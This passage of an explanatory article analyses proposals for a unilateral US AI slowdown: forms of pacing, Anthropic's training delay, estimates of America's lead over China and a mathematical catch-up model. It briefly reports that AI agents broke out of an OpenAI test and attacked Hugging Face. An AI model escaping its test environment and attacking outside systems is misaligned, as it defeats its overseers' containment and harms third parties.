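# Unilateral AI slowdown by democracies: safety measure, industrial policy or national-security risk

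## What a unilateral slowdown is

A unilateral slowdown of artificial intelligence (AI) is a decision by one country, or a group of allied countries, to develop its most capable AI models more slowly than it could, without a matching commitment from its rivals. In practice, the country is the United States and the rival is China. As of early December 2026, no American law requires such a slowdown. The heads of several leading American AI companies have endorsed the general idea, but President Donald Trump has rejected it. One company, Anthropic, has begun to hold back a little on its own. Supporters call a slowdown a safety measure, while critics call it industrial policy for companies that are already ahead, or a risk to national security.

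### How developers build frontier models, and why speed became political

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Building one takes compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them), data, and algorithms, meaning the model's design and training recipe. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and other data while the training algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called the model weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities and is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Later stages train the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute used for the last one, an important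 point in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, so only a few companies can afford to work at the frontier.

Until recently human researchers did nearly all of this work. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within four years models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) later reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

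This loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has described what might happen if the loop closed completely. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, the supply of compute would almost entirely determine the pace of progress, and human engineers would move to oversight and verification.

That prospect made the speed of AI development a political question. One reason to slow down is that developers would have less time to test each model before the next one arrived. But a lead of a few months might also grow by itself, because the country with the better model would have better AI doing its research, and that is a reason not to slow down. Both reasons grow stronger as AI does more of the research.

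### Four policies that people call slowing down

The most direct policy limits the inputs or methods of development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, identifies three candidates in Amodei's proposals: the amount of training compute, the nature and structure of training runs, and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems. A limit can also be conditional. Under a capability checkpoint, a model that reached, for example, a certain success rate at breaking into software would have to pass set tests of alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) before the developer went further. These limits slow the growth of capabilities if they bind, but a compute cap set above what companies would have used anyway has no effect.

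A waiting period is narrower. For a set time after finishing a model, the developer may not use it to help build the next one. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) argued in June that if the laboratory with the top model may not use it for frontier research while everyone else may, the frontier by definition does not advance. Willison does not want a slowdown and was criticising Anthropic for using its own top model for that research. His argument holds only briefly, because the other laboratories could use the model to overtake the restricted one, which would also still have its staff and its previous model.

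How much a waiting period slows a company depends on how much the new model would have sped up its research. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would make research 20% faster. During a 90-day wait, the company does work with the old model that would have taken 75 days with the new one, so it loses 15 days. With a 14-day wait, it loses a little over two. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the company loses 45 days in a 90-day wait. The delay from a given waiting period is therefore small while AI contributes little to research and grows large as AI comes to do most of it.

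In a release delay, the developer withholds a finished model from the public but keeps working. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) defends this approach by comparing it to medicine, where laboratories routinely develop dangerous compounds, but these must pass testing before they reach pharmacies. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds frontier models, leaned towards this approach in September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could choose to withhold what they had developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. For example, OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to the chronology in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

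ChinaTalk does not count release delays as pacing, because they do not slow the growth of capabilities. This seems right, except that lost revenue can indirectly reduce a company's budget for compute. The medical analogy is also limited, because an AI model can cause harm before its release. In July 2026 AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Holland & Knight, about 95% of those agents ran on an internal research model, so a longer wait before public release would not have stopped them.

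A pause is a complete, temporary halt to capability development. The AI Futures Project, a research group under the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked out a version in which the United States and China stop frontier research together for a couple of years and check each other for cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* notes that existing models would keep spreading through the economy in the meantime. A pause by the United States alone, without such an agreement, would be the most extreme form of unilateral slowdown, and hardly anyone in the mainstream debate proposes it.

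Most advocates propose pacing, which means advancing capabilities more slowly than one could, without stopping. Only input limits and waiting periods count as pacing. The slowdown is relative to what would otherwise have happened, which confuses people. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Dean Ball, who signed the July letter on pacing, as saying that most signers he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". A company can therefore double its speed in a year and still be pacing if it could have tripled it, though outsiders will find that hard to check.

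### Who holds back: a company, a country or a bloc

"Unilateral" has at least three meanings in this debate. When Amodei says that Anthropic is acting unilaterally, he means that one company is acting without its competitors. Such restraint puts the company at some disadvantage but does little to slow national AI development, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and another can take the lead. Amodei hopes others will copy the practice.

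Companies could also agree to slow down together. In September 2026, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on all frontier laboratories to set up a joint pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). Antitrust law is an obstacle, because courts treat a bare agreement among competitors to restrict output as illegal whatever its motive. Holland & Knight warn that a promise to "collectively slow capability development" could look like such an agreement. An agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each company choosing its own timetable, would be easier to defend legally but would not slow development.

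A country acts unilaterally when it binds all its own developers and its rivals make no matching commitment. The argument about China depends on this sense of the word. Amodei has called regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because it also covers the unwilling ones. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes that passage in order to attack it.

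Some critics use "unilateral" more broadly. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty*, a partisan piece, describes even an agreement with China as "unilateral technological disarmament", arguing that nobody could verify Chinese compliance and only one side would really slow down. The prediction that China would cheat deserves an answer, but this usage makes every possible slowdown unilateral by definition. A treaty that one side breaks differs from a slowdown that required nothing of the other side, if only because the compliant side can respond when it discovers the breach.

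The idea of a bloc of democracies comes from Amodei's plan, which asks frontier companies "within democratic countries" to coordinate. Dossier counts only two countries at the frontier, the United States and China, and dismisses the French developer Mistral as inconsequential. That count is about right, since Google DeepMind, though headquartered in London, belongs to an American company. A slowdown "by democracies" would therefore slow a handful of firms under American law.

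The allies also matter because the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands, factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea, and materials and equipment from Japan. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. So although the allies have little frontier development of their own to slow, they can strongly influence how fast China moves while the United States holds back. The word "democracies" also implies a view about who ought to win. In a paper on how the competition might stand in 2028, Anthropic writes that democracies must lead in AI and that "America and its allies" are in a position of great strength.

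### From the July letter to the November essay

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or even pause AI development, but gave few specifics. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. Attitudes shifted after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face became public in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its own training and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt.

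On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported over 1,200 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist and Khan say the request rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good way to deal with those risks. Fist and Khan are uncertain about the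 risks but still support preparing the option, because some of the preparation would do little harm if the worry proved overblown.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now: the speed-up from AI that builds AI, and the Hugging Face incident. He dismissed earlier calls for a pause, such as the open letter of 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models are good objects of study, he argued, and an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. The plan had three steps:

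1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
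3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance, while the United States keeps its export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad).

The steps need not come in that order. A country that took the second without waiting for the third would be slowing down unilaterally.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that Trump rejected a slowdown because it would let China catch up, and that the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering". TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies had named a model that the plan would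 delay.

Amodei answered that complaint on 30 November. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. The company wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment; no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News, it moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller-scale research continued and would recover some of the lost time, so this was one company slowing down rather than pausing. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view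 that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race this close.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) is mostly about law and proposes five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, not only before selling it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block dangerous ones. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Regulators would stop the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had kept up.

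The speed limit is a longer version of Anthropic's own wait. According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a Turkish report, the limit would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days and apply to models substantially more capable than earlier ones, and an authority could extend it considerably at its discretion. That discretion may matter more than the starting length, since a regulator could keep a model out of AI research indefinitely by repeatedly extending the wait.

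Critics on the safety side found this too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar repeated a call to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi wrote that companies were already giving evaluators less access than promised, to protect their intellectual property. He also pressed Amodei on the word "pause". Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but that reason applies only to a pause that excludes those states. Amodei has not said whether he would want a pause that included everybody.

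### Three descriptions of one policy

People can classify a policy by its aim, means or effects, and much of the disagreement over a slowdown comes from confusing the three.

A slowdown is a safety measure if it aims to make harm from AI less likely or less severe by giving developers and governments time to work on alignment, security and rules. The slowdown works only if they use the time for that work and the work succeeds.

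A unilateral slowdown is industrial policy if the state uses it to shape which companies or national industries prosper. The state can do this through licences, compulsory audits, antitrust waivers and export controls. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) makes this charge using the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which describes alliances between those who want a rule on principle and those who profit from it. The article says that in this case the same person plays both roles. Even if that is true, the fact that someone would profit from a rule does not show that their principled argument for it is false.

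A unilateral slowdown is a national-security risk if it shrinks or ends the country's lead in a technology with military uses, whatever anyone intended. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) describes it this way in its title.

One law can be a safety measure, an industrial policy and a national-security risk at once. A compulsory 90-day wait could aim at safety, work through a licensing authority that large companies find easier to satisfy than small ones, and shorten the United States' lead over China by some weeks. In that case, evidence for one description is not evidence against the others. Some claims about how a slowdown would affect the lead do conflict, however. Observer reports a worry in China that the American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to stop China catching up, while Leavy and Trump expect a slowdown to help China catch up.

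## How large the lead over China is

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models three to ten months behind the best American ones. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers comparing different things, and almost none can test American companies' unreleased models.

### How researchers date the lead

Researchers measure the lead by giving American and Chinese models the same tests and counting the months since an American model first reached the best Chinese score so far. This number depends on how fast American models improved in the past, so it can differ from the catch-up time, which is how many months Chinese developers would need to draw level if American developers stopped today.

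Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has calculated how far Chinese models trailed the leading models on each day since 2023. It compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, an aggregate score for general ability, and treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap averaged seven months up to December 2025. It was never below four months, and it peaked at 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

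In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese models scored about 145 on the index. The first American model clearly above that level was OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025 and scored about 147, so the lead was about eight months. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops suddenly.

The day of measurement therefore matters a lot, as *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows. On 3 December, the strongest open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score matched one that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, a lag of about three months. The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, though neither model changed in between.

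Raschka compares open-weight models with proprietary ones, not China with the United States. The comparison can still estimate the American lead if no Chinese company has a stronger model that it keeps closed, because the best open-weight model is Chinese and the best proprietary models are American. But an open-weight model can trail the frontier for reasons other than nationality. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the American frontier, almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

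### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of test alone can change the estimated gap by several months. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind in the first months of 2026. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported for Epoch in October that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two earlier Chinese models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. These cybersecurity figures are probably more useful than a general average to someone worried about national security.

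Developers' own claims are less reliable. Moonshot described Kimi K3, released in July, as comparable to the best American models. A joint assessment by the American and British governments found it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to Chris McGuire in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

Chinese models also tend to do better on tests whose questions are public. In *How far behind are open models?*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared open and closed models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. Open models trailed by roughly four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Ihle's explanation, in the Hindustan Times article *China is having another AI moment*, is that Chinese laboratories appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. The article also mentions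 an American government study from May that found a gap similar to the one on Ihle's private tests. If Ihle is right, estimates that rely on public benchmarks understate the lead by about four months. However, his comparison uses only about 110 data points and predates the strongest Chinese models of 2026.

Some of the most quoted figures for the American lead measure performance rather than time. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the lead, while David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put it at six to nine months. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's figure as a performance gap of 2.7%. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the underlying scores. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model had 1,503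 points in March and the best Chinese one 1,464. The 2.7% means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a small difference in preference, but it doesn't show how long China would need to match the American model.

Point gaps also change when the test changes. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found the best open model three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index on 1 September. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap had reached 18 points (65 against 47) by November. American companies had released stronger models, but Artificial Analysis had also changed its method in a way that disadvantaged Chinese models. Raschka avoided this problem by using another Artificial Analysis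 index, which is designed for comparisons over time.

Converting a capability gap into months requires knowing how fast the leader was improving. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated the lead of closed models over open ones from METR's data on how long a task models can complete, measured in human working time. The best closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and the closed models' task length had been doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 doublings, and 0.8 × 5.5 gives a lead of 4.4 months.

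A lead can shrink in months without shrinking in capability if progress speeds up. If the leader's task length doubled every three months instead, a lead of 4.4 months would correspond to tasks about 2.8 times as long. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *On Kimi K3* about the July model, which he judged to be at least four months behind and probably six: "This is less months than before, but the months are denser now."

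### Models that companies have not released

Nearly all these estimates date a model from its public release, but developers have it earlier, sometimes much earlier. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, almost four months before releasing it. If Epoch had counted from the announcement, the December 2025 gap would have been about twelve months instead of eight.

ChinaTalk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the American lead. This would raise Epoch's average from seven months to nine. Increasing the estimate seems right, but the two months are a personal estimate, and ChinaTalk's own summary still puts China six to seven months behind.

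The right correction will also change over time. If American companies start holding finished models back for longer, published gaps will shrink even though nobody's capabilities have changed. Public benchmarks would then be a poor guide to how much a slowdown was reducing the lead, especially if it included release delays.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has tried to explain the lead by its causes. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research and career advice, both describe the calculation:

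1. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, recovers about 6.5 of those months for China.

That leaves 6.5 months, which is about what the benchmarks show.

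The compute ratio depends on what is counted. IFP includes the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Without chips from outside China, the gap would be far larger, since 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI compute as China. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of only about five to one. That analysis is older and covers whole countries, so it doesn't contradict IFP.

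A country's total compute also matters less than how much a single project can use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the group's scenario, China pools 10% of the world's compute in one national project. That could let its best laboratory match or pass OpenAI's share without China acquiring more chips. IFP's ratio is therefore a good guide to the lead only while China's compute stays divided among separate projects.

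Converting a compute advantage into months of lead assumes that the past relationship between the two still holds. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, so IFP's 13-month figure implies that frontier progress has been worth a doubling of compute every three and a quarter months. At that rate, the Federal Reserve's ratio would produce a lead of about eight months, leaving little for distillation to explain. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* treats a tenfold compute advantage as worth one to two years. IFP's rate would make it worth about 11 months, while Alexander's would make a sixteenfold advantage worth 14 to 29 months.

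This step also assumes that both sides get the same results from the same chips. ChinaTalk, citing the Epoch researcher Anson Ho, doubts that scarcity has made Chinese laboratories more efficient, because laboratories with more compute can run more experiments and good ideas from China reach American companies too. Ideas travel quickly. An Epoch AI article describes how they spread through gossip, researchers changing jobs and teams reconstructing a breakthrough from public information. A small academic group came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

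The distillation figure has the weakest evidence. IFP calibrated it partly against experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes one in which a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test. The small model was learning from a much better one made by the same company, whereas a Chinese laboratory near the frontier has less to learn from an American model and needs far more data to learn it. Distillation may therefore help the laboratory less.

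Experts disagree about how much distillation matters. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates, in the same article, that the gap could almost double without distillation, which fits IFP's result. Brookings argues that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories also innovate. thezvi thinks distillation from Claude clearly helped Kimi K3 but attributes many of the model's gains to its size, 2.8 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from following the United States, because followers can also buy older training data cheaply and copy proven methods.

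The match between IFP's remainder and the benchmarks is weaker support for its estimate than it looks. If unreleased models add two months to the real lead, that lead is about 8.5 months instead of 6.5. In that case, either distillation recovers only about 4.5 months or the compute advantage is worth more than 13. IFP's estimate still helps show that China's position depends partly on American progress, but I would not treat the 6.5 months as a measurement.

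### Leads in compute, models and applications

The lead discussed so far is in models. Alexander's November 2025 analysis also considers compute and applications. He put the United States ahead by a factor of ten in compute, and since model quality depends mainly on compute, the American advantage carries over to models. He expects China to be strongest in applications, which are the uses people make of models, for example in factories or weapons.

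In his account, China's "fast follow" strategy uses this difference. China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Meanwhile, it accepts somewhat weaker models, keeps the gap manageable by smuggling chips and taking American advances, and tries to deploy its models faster. A better American model that only answers questions in a data centre might then matter less than a worse Chinese one that runs robots and drones.

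There is some evidence that China emphasises AI applications. Chan described its "AI Plus" programme for bringing AI into manufacturing, health care, government services and other fields in written testimony to a House committee. The programme's existence does not show that China is ahead, however. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many claims about Chinese advantages mistake ambitions for achievements, and that many of the supposed advantages have little to do with frontier capability. They still affect how large a lead Americans think they need.

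Rules on training AI models and rules on using them reduce different leads. Alexander estimated that the disclosure and testing laws then under discussion would add 1 to 2% to the cost of training. That would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold, a loss of less than a week at his own conversion rate. He contrasted these laws with Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which burdens the schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI. Such a law slows applications, where a large stock of chips is little help.

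Pacing would reduce the American lead in models much more than the laws Alexander had in mind, because it directly delays new models. The compute lead would mostly survive, since the chips stay in American data centres and companies can use them to serve customers or do safety research. Applications of existing models could also keep spreading. A release delay, by contrast, mainly slows applications, because most American users have to wait for the newest model.

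## How long a leader can slow before it is overtaken

Many people in this debate assume that a country can slow down by at most the length of its lead. Amodei said in September that pacing by democracies will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", and that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow by more than that. Qian opens an article on American anxiety about China with this passage. David Sacks seems to reason the same way. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that "every month counts".

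On this assumption, a six-month lead gives the leader six extra months. Amodei wants an extra year or two, so most of that time would have to come from an agreement with China.

If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because part of their progress comes from American work and they would have less of it to learn from. The more they slowed, the longer the United States could go at a reduced pace before being overtaken.

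### A follower that learns from the leader

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a small mathematical model to work out how long a leader can slow before it is overtaken. In the model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning everything it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower learns a lot from the leader when it is far behind and almost nothing when it is nearly level.

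The simplest version uses these quantities:

- G is the capability gap between leader and follower, in points on some scale of capability. G₀ is the gap on the day the leader stops.
- a is the follower's own research speed, in points per month.
- δ (delta) is the diffusion rate, the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month.
- u = δG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research on the day the leader stops. If u is 4, the follower owes four fifths of its progress to the leader.

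The follower moves at a speed of a + δG. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks at that same speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

Solving this equation gives the gap after t months:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when the gap reaches zero. Setting G(t) to zero and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time, T:

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

To compare T with the lead, suppose that the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped. It was then covering a + δG₀ points a month, so the lead was L = G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing one by the other gives:

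T/L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

When u is close to zero, this ratio is close to one, and a leader that is six months ahead can stop for about six months before it is overtaken. The ratio rises with u and has no upper limit, so the leader can stop for longer when the follower depends on it more.

With a lead of six months and a u of about 3.9, the halted leader stays ahead for about 12 months. This is twice its lead, because the logarithm of 4.9 is about 1.59, and multiplying it by 4.9/3.9 gives 2.0. The table shows this example month by month, with an initial gap of 100 points. The follower initially advances 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. The last column shows a follower with the same initial speed that learns nothing from the leader.

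| Months since the leader stopped | Gap left, with diffusion | Follower's speed, with diffusion | Gap left, no diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 | 100 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 | 50 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 | – |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 | – |

After six months, the follower with diffusion still has 31 points to gain. Gaining them takes another six months, because by then it is working mostly on its own.

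### Where the twelve months come from

Gan's model assumes the 12 months rather than deriving them. The figure comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, which put the American lead at four to eight months and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The paper's reason is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

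Gan used the formula to calculate how much the follower must depend on diffusion for a six-month lead to last 12 months. The result is a u of about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. A fuller version of the model, in which research speeds up over time, gives 81%. Nobody has measured this share, and the required value changes a lot with the assumed lead. If catching up still takes 12 months, diffusion must supply 94% of the follower's progress when the lead is four months, but only 58% when it is eight.

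The last section's estimates of China's dependence offer a rough check on the 12-month figure. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. A China working alone would therefore take 13 to 14 months to reach today's American level if it matched the past American pace. China is actually less far behind and could still study existing American models after a halt, so it would probably need between six and 13 months. Twelve months is within this range, though near the top.

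An estimate based on compute is less favourable. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research is 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level of capability. The model assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, so this follower has the equivalent of 1.7% of the leader's compute. That looks too low for China. The Institute for Progress estimates a sixteenfold American advantage, which would give China about 6% of American compute and research a quarter as fast.

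Gan also reports that a stronger follower, still six months behind, needs 9.1 months to catch up if its own research is 27% as fast as the leader's, and 7.6 months if it is 42% as fast. So if the sixteenfold estimate is right, a halted United States would stay ahead for a little over nine months instead of 12.

The margin is smaller still between single companies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. At equal capability, this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast. Gan's figures suggest that the Chinese laboratory, at that relative speed, would catch up in about seven months. This is barely longer than the lead itself, so the common assumption might not be far wrong for a complete halt.

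### Slowing down instead of stopping

Most advocates want pacing, not a halt. Let the leader move at ν (nu) points a month. The gap now grows by ν and shrinks by a + δG:

dG/dt = ν − a − δG

If the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research (ν ≥ a), the follower never draws level. It learns less from the leader as the gap narrows, and its own research alone is not fast enough to pass. The gap settles at (ν − a)/δ, where the follower's research and learning together match the leader's pace. If the leader moves more slowly than the follower's own research, the follower eventually passes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first.

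In this model, a leader stays ahead as long as it moves faster than the follower's own research. If it moves slower than that, the size of its lead determines how long it has before it is overtaken. The leader in the example above could cut its speed to slightly over a fifth of the original and stay ahead. If it ran at half speed for two years, it would lose 12 months of progress, twice its lead, but would still be ahead by about 40 of the original 100 points. The assumption that a country can slow down only by as much as it leads is therefore false for a follower like this one.

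Slowing down still shortens the time a rival needs to catch up, because it narrows the gap. The next table uses the same formulas to show where the gap, the lead and the catch-up time eventually settle at several speeds.

| Leader's speed | Gap (points) | Lead (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| Three quarters | 69 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| Half | 37 | 4.5 | 6.8 |
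| A quarter | 6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

At half speed, the lead shrinks by only a quarter, while the catch-up time falls by almost half. The lead shrinks less because both countries are now moving slowly, so a month of lead represents fewer points than before. A government that watched only the published lead could miss how much of its margin it had lost. The change is gradual, though, and after one year at half speed the catch-up time would still be about eight months.

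The catch-up time limits how long the leader can wait before speeding up again. AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. This works only if American officials notice the danger and companies get back to full speed before the catch-up time runs out. A government that always wanted six months in reserve could halt for only six months in this example, but it could run at half speed indefinitely. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer, which makes it hard to use this reasoning to choose a speed.

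The simple equations hold the follower's research speed constant, which is unrealistic over several years. In Gan's full model, compute doubles every six months and better AI makes research faster. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader that puts at least 0.86% of its compute into capability research, compared with the 50% it uses at full speed, is never passed. If the share is 0.5%, the follower can pass it after about 20 months.

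The 0.86% figure depends on the weak follower in the calibration. To stay ahead, the leader must put about as much compute into capability research as the follower does. If China also uses half of its compute for research, a sixteenfold American advantage makes the minimum share about 3%. With Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one advantage for the two countries as a whole, the minimum is between 5% and 6%. A single American laboratory with 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute would need about 14% to stay ahead by itself.

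AI Futures Project suggests that companies might be required to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. That 5% is enough against a sixteenfold disadvantage but slightly too little against a ninefold one, unless the safety research also improves capabilities, as the group expects. It is also well below the 14%. Such a rule would be safest if regulators could raise the 5% when China gained compute.

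Parrack reaches a similar conclusion without Gan's equations, and argues that the real American advantage is a multi-year lead in compute, while the lead in research is only a few months. The United States could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security, or it could use twice as much compute as China for research and extend its lead.

Parrack adds that pacing might slow development only a little, because OpenAI has already lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If more careful development avoided such setbacks, it would recover some of the time lost to pacing. That seems plausible for a slowdown of a few weeks, but the time recovered can't make up for a year at half speed.

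A leader that is overtaken can still finish first. Gan simulates a leader that stops for 36 months while the follower keeps going. The follower passes it after a year, but the leader restarts with three years of accumulated compute and still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. This result again relies on a follower whose research is very slow. Finishing first also wouldn't help if China could use a temporary lead to do something decisive, such as gain a lasting military advantage.

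### What would buy the leader more time

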